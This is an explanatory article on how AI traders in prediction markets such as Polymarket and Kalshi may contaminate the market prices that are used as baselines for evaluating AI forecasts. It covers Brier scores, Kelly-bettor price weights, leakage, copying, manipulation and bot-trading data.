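# AI traders in prediction markets and the use of market prices to judge AI forecasts

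## Market prices as a yardstick for AI forecasters

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A contract's price changes as people trade it, and because it stays between $0 and $1, people commonly read it as a current estimate of the event's probability. Researchers have found these prices convenient for testing how well AI models forecast. They ask a model a question, record the price on an exchange such as Polymarket or Kalshi, wait for the question's resolution (its official settling as yes or no), and check whether the model's forecast or the market price was closer to the outcome. The market baseline is the price, taken at a stated time, that serves as the reference forecast in such a test.

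The more AI traders influence a prediction market's price, the less a comparison with that price shows whether AI forecasts better than people. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a central bank will cut its main rate in December, the contract trades at 55 cents, and the bank does cut. The model came closer than the market, but some of the traders behind the 55 cents were themselves running models, so the test partly compares one model with others. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had its first AI traders in January 2024, on a play-money market, according to an essay in Asterisk (2026) by the person who runs the company.

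### Contracts, order books and market makers

A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A "no" contract on the same question pays $1 if it doesn't happen, so the pair is always worth $1, and if yes costs 55 cents, no should cost about 45. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects to gain 5 cents per contract by buying yes at 55 cents, and someone who puts it at 50% expects the same gain from buying no at 45. Each side's trades push the price towards its own estimate until the amount traders want to buy at 55 cents matches the amount others want to sell. This balance is why people read a price of 55 cents as a probability of about 55%.

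A market price reflects the balance of money on each side, so it can differ from the average of traders' opinions. A trader with a large account can move the price further than many small ones, and a firm that buys yes to insure itself against the event pushes the price up even if it has no particular view of how likely the event is. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) describes the price only as "meant to represent" the likelihood of the outcome.

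Fees make the market price a slightly less precise measure of traders' forecasts still. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), which replays recorded Kalshi trading to test software agents, gives the fee for accepting an existing offer as 7% of the price times one minus the price, with the price in dollars. At 55 cents, the fee is 1.7 cents. A trader then expects to profit from buying yes only if their estimate is above 56.7%, and from buying no only if it is below 53.3%. A trader with a forecast of 56% gains nothing by accepting either offer, so the forecast may not affect the price.

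Polymarket and Kalshi match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The exchange takes no side. In the opinion piece *The Casinoification of Our Culture*, Panero gives the example of a Kalshi contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 Republican nomination. $10,000 buys 31,250 yes contracts at 32 cents, other traders put up $21,250 for the same number of no contracts at 68 cents, and whichever side is right collects the whole $31,250. The highest offer to buy (the bid) and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) normally differ, so analysts usually treat the midpoint as the price. This choice hardly matters in a busy market, but in a quiet one the bid might be 40 cents and the ask 70 cents, and the resulting 55% forecast need not reflect any recent trade.

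Manifold, a play-money site on which users write the questions, relies instead on an automated market maker: a formula that always quotes a price and moves it with every purchase. The textbook formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule of the economist Robin Hanson. Write *Y* and *N* for the numbers of yes and no contracts sold so far, and *b* for a constant that the operator chooses. The price of yes is then

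*p* = e^(*Y*/*b*) / (e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*)),

and lifting it from *p₀* to *p₁* costs *b* × ln[(1 − *p₀*)/(1 − *p₁*)]. If *b* is 100, a lone trader whose model gives 60% pays about 12 units to lift the price from 0.55 to 0.60, after which the displayed price is simply that trader's forecast. On an order book the same trader would have to buy up every offer below 60 cents, and the cost would depend on how many other people had posted one.

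A market maker also quotes a price before anyone has traded. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which compares language models with Manifold prices, uses this opening value where a market had no bets before the model's training cutoff. The question's creator sets the value, which is 0.5 by default. No trades contribute to that default, so a model that beats it has not outperformed a crowd.

### What people trade on Polymarket and Kalshi

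Both exchanges have grown fast. Their combined monthly volume rose from $2.0 billion in July 2025 to $53.0 billion in July 2026 and was $47 billion in August, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). Sports account for most of that volume, and cryptocurrency is a distant second. The percentages below are calculated from Pew's dollar figures.

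| Volume in July 2026 | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | $31.4bn (78%) | $10.6bn (82%) |
| Cryptocurrency | $6.1bn (15%) | $1.2bn (9%) |
| Politics | $0.2bn (0.4%) | $0.7bn (6%) |
| Other | $2.4bn (6%) | $0.4bn (3%) |
| Total | $40.1bn | $12.9bn |

The World Cup was on in July, but sports continued to dominate Kalshi's volume after the tournament ended. Chernikova (2026) reported in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* that sports contracts and "combos" (several bets in one) made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. UA.News, citing Fortune, reported in *Kalshi reaches $40 billion valuation in the US* that even on the day of the US midterm elections, sports volume on Kalshi was 23 times that of the midterm contracts. By contrast, in October and November 2024,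 before Kalshi had introduced sports, politics accounted for 90% of its volume and 65% of Polymarket's.

These totals overstate the money spent, because they count each contract at the $1 it might pay, not at the price the buyer paid. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), an AI-written page that relays figures from the venture investor Andreessen Horowitz, gives $123.6 billion for the whole sector in October 2026 by this measure but only $22.7 billion in cash paid, or about 18 cents per contract. Parlays, which pay only if several things happen, probably explain part of the gap, since they cost little relative to their face value. Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (2026) attributes about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion in the third quarter to them.

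Benchmarks for AI forecasters, by contrast, favour politics and world events, so the headline volume is a poor guide to the prices they use. The Asterisk essay examined about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges and classed 6,797 as potentially useful to anyone other than a bettor. Those 6,797 markets drew around $466 million a month in early 2026. Pew Research Center put the combined total for February at $18.6 billion, though the two sources may measure volume differently. The median market on risks such as military strikes or bank failures had $82,000 of trading over its life. For markets on indicators such as inflation, which help readers to interpret the news, the median had fallen to $13,000 by the end of 2025. One determined trader, human or automated, may account for much of the money in a market that small.

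### The Brier score and market edge

Most evaluations score a forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and a lower score is better. In the rate-cut example, the model's score is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 and the market's is (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025. Market edge is the market baseline's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same questions, so the model's edge is 0.0425. If the bank had left its rate unchanged, the model would have scored 0.36 and the market 0.3025, for an edge of −0.0575. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting an honest probability.

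A single question is very weak evidence that a model forecasts better than the market. Suppose the true chance of a cut was 60%, as the model forecast, while the market price implied 55%. The model's expected edge is then 0.6 × 0.0425 − 0.4 × 0.0575 = 0.0025, which is the square of the 5-point gap. Whether the bank cuts changes the edge by 0.1, which is forty times the expected edge. An evaluator would need about 1,500 independent questions like this one for the average edge to be two standard errors above zero.

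Real edges are not expected to be much larger. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses a measure called Alpha, which is close to market edge. It argues that busy Polymarket markets are already near calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. A model can then gain only by separating likely from unlikely events more sharply than the price does, and the paper estimates this advantage at 0.01 to 0.03. An edge of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points between the price and a perfectly informed forecast. Because these edges are so small, a modest change in the baseline can create or erase one.

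### Why evaluators want a market baseline

A raw Brier score is hard to interpret. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25, while drawing probabilities at random between 0 and 1 earns about 0.33 on average, and either could be taken as the score of an uninformed forecaster. Scores reported for skilled people also vary. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduces KalshiBench, a benchmark of Kalshi questions, places superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) at 0.15 to 0.20. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov place them at about 0.10 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that mixes several sources of questions, most likely because the questions differ in difficulty. For a similar reason, the Asterisk essay could not compare the accuracy of the real-money exchanges with that of Manifold, since too few questions overlapped.

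One remedy is to compare the score with what a forecaster would get by always answering the base rate, the share of questions in the set that resolve yes. If that share is 40%, this forecaster scores 0.24. KalshiBench reports improvement over a baseline of this kind. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also uses base rates, and adds the differences in score between pairs of models on the questions that both answered. But the base rate is the same for every question in the set, while a market price is specific to each question. When the answer is nearly certain, the price is near 0 or 1 and the market's own score is low, so a model gets no credit for answering an easy question correctly.

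The other difficulty is the wait for outcomes. A question about next year's election cannot be scored until next year, by which point the developer may well have replaced the model, whereas a price is available at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid the wait in a different way, by eliciting probabilities for related events and computing the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against them. They found substantial incoherence in forecasts about stock returns. Their method needs no outcomes, but it measures only coherence, and coherent probabilities can still be wrong.

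An agent's trading profit or loss depends heavily on how much it trades. In Arora and Malpani's test on four recorded Kalshi events, a small language model lost $110.62, while an agent that traded at random lost $5.13. But the language model traded 2,077 contracts and the random agent 83, so the language model lost slightly less per contract (about 5 cents against 6). Four events and one weak model are not enough to rank agents, but the example shows why evaluators who care about forecasts prefer to score the probabilities directly.

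### Three uses of a market price

Evaluators put prices to three different uses, and an AI trader behind the price matters differently in each.

Before a question resolves, an evaluator can use the market price as a stand-in for the truth and score a model by the squared difference between its forecast and the price. If the price is 0.55, a model that gives 0.60 has an error of 0.0025. This method is quick, but it can never show that a model is better than the market, because it counts every departure from the price as a mistake. The Asterisk essay describes a case where the price was far from the outcome. A Kalshi contract on whether German COVID cases would pass 35,000 in a week of late December 2021 stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and then resolved yes. A model that had given 30% would have looked badly wrong against the price, even though its forecast was closer to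 the outcome. Looser versions of this method have spread beyond forecasting. *StakeBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand traders' comments, uses positions, later trades and movements in the odds as labels instead of human annotation. *WorldReasoner* (2026) uses price moves to identify which events before an outcome were important.

Once a market resolves, evaluators can score both the model's forecast and the market price against the outcome. Market edge is a comparison of this kind. The comparison is fair only if the model and the traders had access to the same information, and a price just before resolution reflects news that a model with an earlier training cutoff never had. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* therefore uses the last price on or before each model's cutoff date. *Hindcast* (2026), which replays old markets for language models, instead lets models use information up to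 the day before each market closes, so the matching price comes from a time when many questions are nearly settled. Evaluators can fix the timing by choosing a price from the right date, but the date doesn't tell them who set that price, and they have tended to assume that humans did. For example, KalshiBench's guide to reading scores describes 0.20 as roughly the level of "human forecasters on prediction markets".

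A model can also use the market price as an input. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether particular words would come up in a company's earnings call. Models were better calibrated when the prompt presented the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, and combining their forecasts with the price improved performance further. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list older ForecastBench results in which the top language model scored 0.136 without access to a crowd forecast and 0.122 with it. Outside research, the asset manager Franklin Templeton told Chernikova that it uses an AI analyst to feed prediction-market data into its investment views, though it does not trade on the markets itself.

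A test can give a model the market price in its prompt and then compare the model's forecast with that same price. A model that merely repeats the price then scores exactly as well as the market, with a market edge of zero on every question, without making a forecast of its own.

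## What it means for a price to contain AI forecasts

A model can repeat a market price, but AI forecasts also influence the price. The price weight of a group's forecasts is how much the price moves for each point those forecasts move. Suppose every AI forecast on a question rose by ten percentage points while the news, people's own judgement and everyone's money stayed the same. If the price then rose by one point, AI forecasts would have a price weight of 0.1. If the price did not change, their weight would be zero, even if AI traders had bought and sold heavily.

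A market baseline is contaminated if an evaluator presents it as independent of AI but AI forecasts have a positive price weight in it. For example, if AI forecasts helped to set a 55-cent price, the baseline is contaminated when the evaluator calls that price the view of a human crowd. If the evaluator calls it a blend of human and AI forecasts, the baseline isn't contaminated, but a model that beats it hasn't been shown to forecast better than people. Any positive weight contaminates a baseline presented as independent of AI, but how much this matters depends on the size of the weight. A weight of 0.001 would be too small to affect any comparison.

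Exchanges publish prices and trades but not price weights. Calculating a weight requires a theory of how traders' forecasts combine into a price, and the main theories can imply different weights for the same traders.

### What a price averages

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that traders care only about expected profit, so each bets their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced, however small the gap. Because a yes contract and a no contract together pay $1, the price of yes equals the share of all the money that is bet on yes. A price of 42 cents then shows only that traders, human or AI, with 42% of the money think the event is more likely than that, and that those with the other 58% think it is less likely. If the price is *p*, the average forecast could be anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², or between about 0.18 and 0.66 at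 a price of 42 cents.

Under Manski's assumptions, the price in the example is 40 cents and the AI forecasts have no price weight. Above 40 cents, only the AI traders would buy yes, and they have 10% of the money. At 40 cents, the human traders don't mind which side they take, and the market balances when they put $30 on yes and $60 on no. An AI forecast of 0.70 or 0.90 would lead to the same orders and price.

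This result is so stark partly because all the humans make the same forecast. If their forecasts were spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.50, the price would be about 42.7 cents. It would fall to about 40.9 cents if the AI forecast dropped from 0.60 to 0.35, because the AI traders would switch to buying "no" contracts. A rise in the AI forecast from 0.60 to 0.90 would still not change the price.

Most people stake more when they think the price is further from the truth, and few bet everything they have on a small gap. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) modelled such traders with logarithmic utility, so each doubling of their money is worth the same to them. Demand then grows in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, and the price equals the average forecast. If wealthier traders hold different views from poorer ones, the price is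 the wealth-weighted average. For other common attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that the price typically stays within about one percentage point of the average when forecasts span ten points. The price differs more from the average when traders disagree more or when the price is near 0 or 1. Gjerstad's *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* also found that Manski's result depends heavily on traders' attitude to risk.

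Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied to an early version of Manski's paper that supporters of prediction markets claim only that prices predict well, whether or not they equal the average belief. This is a good answer for an evaluator who just wants an accurate reference forecast, but one who presents the price as the human view also needs to know whose forecasts went into it.

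### A market of Kelly bettors

The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing the size of a bet so that the bettor's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. A trader with forecast *q* who faces a price *p* stakes the fraction (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of their money on yes if *q* is higher, or (*p* − *q*)/*p* on no if it is lower. This is also how a trader with logarithmic utility would bet. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that when everyone bets this way, the price is the wealth-weighted mean of the forecasts:

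*p* = Σ *wᵢqᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is trader *i*'s share of all the money. In the example, the price is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42.

| | Human traders | AI traders |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Money before the bet | $90.00 | $10.00 |
| Stake at a price of 42 cents | $4.29 on no | $3.10 on yes |
| Contracts bought | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| Money if the event happens | $85.71 | $14.29 |
| Money if it doesn't | $93.10 | $6.90 |

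In this example, the AI forecasts have a weight of 0.1 in the price, equal to the AI traders' share of the money. If those forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the price would rise from 42 to 43 cents. If the AI traders instead agreed with the humans at 0.40, the weight would still be 0.1, but the price would be 40 cents with or without them.

AI influence looks much larger when measured by trading volume. The AI traders are on one side of every contract in this market, and they put up $3.10 of the $7.39 staked, or 42%. A study that measured AI influence by their share of contracts or of money staked would overstate it at least fourfold.

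### Why better forecasters gain weight

When the event happens, each trader's money is multiplied by the ratio of their forecast to the price. For the AI traders this is 0.60/0.42, or about 1.43, which turns $10 into $14.29. The AI traders now have 14.3% of the money, so their price weight rises to 0.143. If both groups made the same forecasts on the next question, the price would be 42.9 cents. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) and the AI traders' weight falls to 0.069.

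Over many questions, a trader gains weight by having a lower log loss than the price. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. If the two groups kept disagreeing in this way and the true probability was always 0.60, the AI traders would typically have half the money after about 27 independent questions. If the true probability was always 0.40, they would lose weight just as steadily.

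Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved that, over any number of questions, the price's total log loss exceeds its best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's starting share of the money. For AI traders who start with 10%, this limit is about 2.3 in total, or 0.0023 per question over a thousand questions. A consistently better AI forecaster would lose nearly all of its average advantage over the price because its own trades would increasingly set the price.

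### A small group of active traders

If accurate traders accumulate money, a few of them may come to influence the price much more than everyone else. The marginal-trader hypothesis holds that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price, even when the average participant is biased. Economists proposed it in 1992 to explain why prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, were accurate even though its traders were unrepresentative.

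Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested the hypothesis with anonymised trades that Kalshi supplied from its 2024 election markets. About 5% of traders made more than 100 trades, and they accounted for 93% of volume. Politics affected betting among people who made ten trades or fewer. Where the Republican vote in a trader's home area was 10 percentage points higher, the share of money on Republican positions was about 5 points higher. For traders with more than 100 trades, the difference was 0.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

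The study supports the hypothesis, but it covers a single election and largely infers who set the price from who traded most. Volume can mislead, as the Kelly example shows. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung looked instead at whose trades moved prices towards the correct outcome. They studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and, according to The Jerusalem Post, found that roughly 3% of traders accounted for most of this movement. They also flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before one event and went inactive after it. crypto.news reported that these suspected insiders moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did. So a group's price weight can differ greatly from its share of the money as well as from its share of volume.

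How much a model's forecasts affect a price may depend much less on how many people use the model than on who they are. Thousands of casual bettors who consult chatbots could leave the price almost unchanged, while one well-funded account that trades often on a model's forecasts could move it a lot.

### What limits the growth of price weight

The Kelly result assumes that traders leave their winnings in the market, that they pay no fees, and that no new traders join. None of these assumptions holds in real markets.

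If the AI traders withdraw their $4.29 profit after the event happens, they have $10 of the remaining $95.71, and their weight is 0.104 instead of 0.143. New money can also undo the gain. If the AI traders instead keep their profit in the market and newcomers who also put the chance at 0.40 deposit $100, the AI traders' $14.29 is only 7.1% of the total. Trading on Polymarket and Kalshi has grown fast, so new money has probably diluted successful traders considerably, though some newcomers may be running models too.

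A position limit stops a confident trader from betting more. If the AI traders in the example were a single account with a $1 limit, and the limit didn't restrict the humans, the price would be about 40.7 cents. Raising the AI forecast from 0.60 to 0.90 wouldn't change the price, because the account would already be at its limit.

PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, had a Brier score of 0.219 in the 2024 presidential race, compared with 0.166 to 0.185 for markets without such a cap and 0.241 to 0.252 for poll-based forecasting models. Crane and Strumpf suggest that the cap kept profit-driven traders from setting PredictIt's price. But these scores all depend on one outcome, so they largely show which sources gave Trump a higher probability. Newer exchanges have far looser limits. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle individual trades of up to $100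 million (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*).

Fees, which already keep small disagreements out of the price, also take money from frequent traders even when their forecasts are good.

Traders often bet less than the full Kelly amount because they don't fully trust their own forecasts. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that someone who stakes half the Kelly amount affects the price like a full Kelly bettor with half the money. If the AI traders did this while everyone else bet the full amount, the AI traders' weight would fall from 0.10 to 0.053 and the price would be 41.1 cents.

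### Which traders bring AI forecasts into the price

An AI forecasting trader is one whose orders depend on probabilities produced by an AI model, meaning that the trader would have placed a different order if the model had given a different probability. This definition includes people who trade on a model's forecasts and excludes trading programs that don't use them.

A market maker offers, for example, to buy at 41 cents and sell at 43, and earns the difference. It can trade a great deal without having an opinion about the event. In Crane and Strumpf's data, four-fifths of the volume from traders with more than 100 trades came from accounts that held both sides of a contract, as market makers would. A program that adjusts its quotes only to balance its purchases and sales adds no AI forecast. But if it centres its quotes on a model's probability, it is an AI forecasting trader. It can then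 move the midpoint between bid and ask without trading, so its price weight could be larger than its share of volume.

An arbitrageur profits from inconsistent prices. If yes costs 42 cents and no costs 55, a program can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. The program needs no forecast, so it isn't an AI forecasting trader. But it can spread AI forecasts between markets. If AI traders push up a contract's price on Kalshi, an arbitrageur may sell it there and buy the equivalent contract on Polymarket until the prices match. The Polymarket price is then partly an AI forecast, even if no AI forecasting trader uses that exchange. Price weight should therefore include indirect effects, but the label "AI forecasting trader" should apply only to traders who use a model's probabilities directly, because a broader label would cover anyone who looks at a price.

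The same rule applies to a bot that mirrors the trades of a successful wallet. If a human expert owns the wallet, the bot adds no AI forecast. If the wallet's owner follows a model, the bot increases that model's price weight, even though the bot itself contains no model. Suppose bots that copy the AI traders exactly add another $10 to the Kelly example. The price weight of the AI forecasts rises from 0.10 to 20/110, or about 0.18, and the price rises to 43.6 cents.

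A person who asks a chatbot for a probability and then trades by hand is an AI forecasting trader if the answer affects the order. Often the answer will only partly determine the order. Suppose people with $30 of the humans' $90 move their estimates halfway from 0.40 to a chatbot's 0.60. The price rises to 45 cents, and AI forecasts now have a weight of 0.25 in it, though the original AI traders still have only 10% of the money.

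Records that separate automated from manual orders would miss people who consult a model and then trade by hand. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, labelled orders on Manifold as automated if they came through the site's programming interface. Programs made 17 to 20% of purchases by traders other than the market's creator. In markets on outside events, the net effect of these automated orders was to move the price −0.1 percentage points towards the correct outcome, while manual orders by those traders moved it 34 points. Moves in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so the result doesn't prove that the programs had no weight in the price. It shows that a large share of purchases can add very little information, but not how many of the human traders had consulted a model.

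A model that only repeats the current price gives traders no reason to trade, so its Kelly stake and price weight are both zero. But a model that repeats an outdated price can move the market. If it takes yesterday's price of 42 cents from a news article, and new information has since raised the price to 50 cents, a trader who follows the model will buy No shares and push the price back towards 42 cents.

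Statistical election models are harder to classify, because they also turn data into probabilities and traders have followed them for years. It is best to define contamination relative to the kind of system being tested. When an evaluator compares a language model with people, a statistical model of the polls can count as one of the tools people use. But if the evaluator is testing a poll-based model, traders who follow such models contaminate the baseline.

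A market's price doesn't always follow a popular model's forecast. In autumn 2024, prediction markets put Trump's chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did. Crane and Strumpf calculate that anyone who trusted one of those models and bet against Kalshi's presidential prices would have lost money.

### Leakage, copying, wash trading and manipulation

Several other problems can make a comparison with a market unreliable, and they need different remedies.

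Temporal leakage occurs when a model has information from after the date of its supposed forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens, including search engines that return pages edited later and training data that runs past the stated cutoff. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. If a test in 2025 uses only resolved questions and asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Leakage differs from contamination, which affects the price rather than the model's forecast. Testing on questions that haven't resolved yet prevents leakage but not contamination, which it may make worse because current markets probably have more AI traders than old ones.

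A model copies when it reports a market price it was shown or found instead of making its own forecast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it since May 2023, so a model could find their forecasts and repeat them. Copying differs from contamination, in which models' forecasts influence the price. Both can happen at once. In the Kelly example, a model that reports 42% repeats a number that already includes other models' forecasts. Hiding the price from the model would prevent the copying but not the contamination.

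Wash trading means buying from oneself, usually to make a market look busier. The trader's holdings don't change, and the trades contain no new information about the event. If the accounts belong to bots, wash trading raises the bots' share of volume but doesn't necessarily give any AI forecast more weight in the price.

Manipulators trade to move the price, whatever they think of the event. Their trades can affect the price in the same way as an honest forecast. A manipulator with $10 who bets as if the probability were 0.60 moves the price in the example to 42 cents, as the AI traders do. If the true probability is 0.40, the manipulator should expect to lose about 15 cents, the same as an honest trader with a poor model. In 2024 one Polymarket trader bet about $45 million on Trump, and the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained the high price. Sethi withdrew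 the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

Earlier research offers some evidence that such distortions fade. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites laboratory markets in which other traders anticipated biased orders and discounted them, and real manipulation attempts that moved prices only briefly. Simulations by Smart and colleagues also produced temporary shifts, which were larger when the manipulator had more of the market's money and lasted longer when other traders followed the price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* itself studies a different tactic, in which traders move the price of the underlying asset that decides how a contract pays out. This can change the outcome, and therefore the scores of both the model and the market.

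## How much AI trades on Polymarket and Kalshi

No published study appears to have measured how much AI forecasts affect prices on Polymarket or Kalshi. Trading records show that a small number of very active accounts do most of the trading, and many of these accounts are probably run by programs. But most trading bots don't seem to rely on forecasts from AI models, and much of the evidence about those that do comes from the companies that run them.

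### What the trading records contain

Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can look up what each account, or wallet, has bought and sold. Each trade record lists the two wallets, what each handed over, the fee and an order reference, according to Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026). It doesn't show whether a person or a program placed the order, or why, so researchers have to infer automation from trading behaviour.

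The blockchain also leaves out offers that nobody accepts, because Polymarket matches orders on its own systems and records only completed trades on the blockchain. A separate feed shows offers appearing and disappearing, but not which wallets made them. A bot could shift the midpoint between bid and ask all day by changing its quotes, without its wallet showing any trades. The feed is also a poor guide to whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. When Dubach used it to infer this, the result matched the blockchain only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

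*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) notes that Kalshi does not make account data available, and that the public data on Polymarket exclude its newer US platform. Both exchanges presumably know which orders reach them through their programming interfaces, but neither appears to have published what share of orders that is.

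"Bots' share of volume" can mean either the share of trades that involve a bot or the share of trade sides that bots take. If 60 of 100 equal trades are between a bot and a person, 20 are between two bots and 20 are between two people, bots take part in 80% of trades but make up 50% of the sides. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket's raw records include both sides of each match, so adding them up counts the same volume twice. After correcting for this, it finds $28.4 billion of volume from January 2024 to March 2026.

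### A few accounts do most of the trading

Crane and Strumpf's Kalshi records cover the 33 days up to the 2024 election. Silverman, Popper and Patino analysed every Polymarket wallet active since the start of 2025 for Bloomberg (*Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*), and PYMNTS repeats their volume figure in *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*. Pew Research Center sampled accounts from the latest trades on ten busy events, which over-represents frequent traders. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*) and Jia and Sun (*Beyond Profit Rankings*, 2027) studied who makes money.

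| Source | Data | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane and Strumpf | Kalshi election markets | 4 October to 5 November 2024 | 0.2% of users made over 5,000 trades each and account for 78.7% of volume |
| PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg | About 2 million Polymarket wallets | January 2025 to April 2026 | 5% of wallets account for 75% of volume |
| Pew Research Center | 11,989 Polymarket accounts | 7 May to 19 June 2026 | 11% made at least 1,000 trades; the median was 46 |
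| Akey and colleagues | 588 million Polymarket trades | Since 2022 | The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of profits |
| Jia and Sun | 1.54 million Polymarket wallets | 2026, to 17 October | The top 1% of wallets took 89.2% of profits |

An account that made more than 5,000 trades in Crane and Strumpf's data averaged over 150 a day. They describe such a user as either "monitoring the market continuously or trading by algorithm". Software probably runs most of these accounts, but the data can't confirm it.

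Bloomberg's analysis used a rule by Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor at the University of San Diego. The rule labels a wallet a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it trades, or makes at least 1,000 trades in total. The typical bot under this rule made 89 trades per active day, against 2.2 for everyone else, so the rule separates two very different groups. At the margin, however, it can misclassify both people and programs. Someone who made slightly more than two trades a day by hand throughout Bloomberg's sixteen months would count as a bot. The rule would miss a program that made ten trades a week on a language model's forecasts, which is the kind of trader that contaminates a market baseline.

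Other classifications use different clues. Bitquery (2026), a blockchain data company, examined when each wallet traded and the time between its trades from September 2025 to mid-August 2026, and also concluded that very few wallets do most of the trading. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Fill-Side Non-Retail Trading on Polymarket*, studied market makers, arbitrageurs and other "non-retail" traders in 13.4 million trades from one week in April 2026. Such clues may reveal automation or a trader's role, but they can't show whether a trader uses an AI model's probabilities.

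Market making is less concentrated than trading as a whole. Dubach measured maker concentration in 600 Polymarket markets over 28 days in early 2026, using the Herfindahl index, the sum of the makers' squared shares. The median market had an index of about 0.031, equivalent to 32 makers with equal shares, so one wallet is unlikely to set the price alone in a typical market. But a tenth of markets had the equivalent of about eight equal makers or fewer, and one to three wallets dominated some thin or niche markets. If a single firm owned several of the wallets, the true concentration would be higher.

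### What most trading bots do

The most profitable traders on Polymarket tend to be market makers. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders post offers and wait, while unsuccessful traders accept other traders' offers. Silverman and colleagues report that the market makers did particularly well on sports.

A market maker's profit doesn't show whether the maker forecasts. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined about 24 hours of Polymarket contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall within five minutes. The sample had 738,393 trades, worth about $14 each on average. Persistent market makers earned 91.4% of their profit when contracts settled, and less than 9% by buying and selling beforehand. Correct forecasts could produce this pattern, but the paper suggests that these makers may instead have posted prices far enough from the current one that incoming news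 rarely made them a bad deal. A maker could do this with a simple estimate of how much Bitcoin's price moves in five minutes.

Della Vedova also concluded that bots don't profit by predicting better. The traders he classed as retail picked the right outcome more often than the bots, but lost money because they traded late and at bad prices. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of his paper, reports that skill at forecasting and skill at execution were almost unrelated. This is weaker evidence against AI forecasting than it seems, because how often a trader is right depends partly on the prices they buy at. A trader who buys only at 95 cents will be right about 95% of the time and break even, while a good forecaster who pays 30 cents for contracts with a 40% chance will lose most bets but still profit. Some of the bots that got in early at good prices may have had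 good forecasts.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, a paper from August 2025, estimated that arbitrageurs extracted about $40 million from Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025 (reported in Chepkova 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*). Arbitrageurs don't need a forecast. They can exploit mismatched yes and no prices on a single question or inconsistent prices on related questions. Suppose a ceasefire by June trades at 40 cents and a ceasefire by December at 35 cents. A program can buy yes on December for 35 cents and no on June for 60 cents. It spends 95 cents and will collect $2 if the ceasefire comes between the two dates and $1 otherwise.

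The $40 million estimate probably doesn't cover every kind of arbitrage. The study focused mainly on guaranteed profits, according to Craig, a reporter at DL News. Its researchers suggested that traders might also exploit looser links, such as the effect of a semi-final result on the market for the final.

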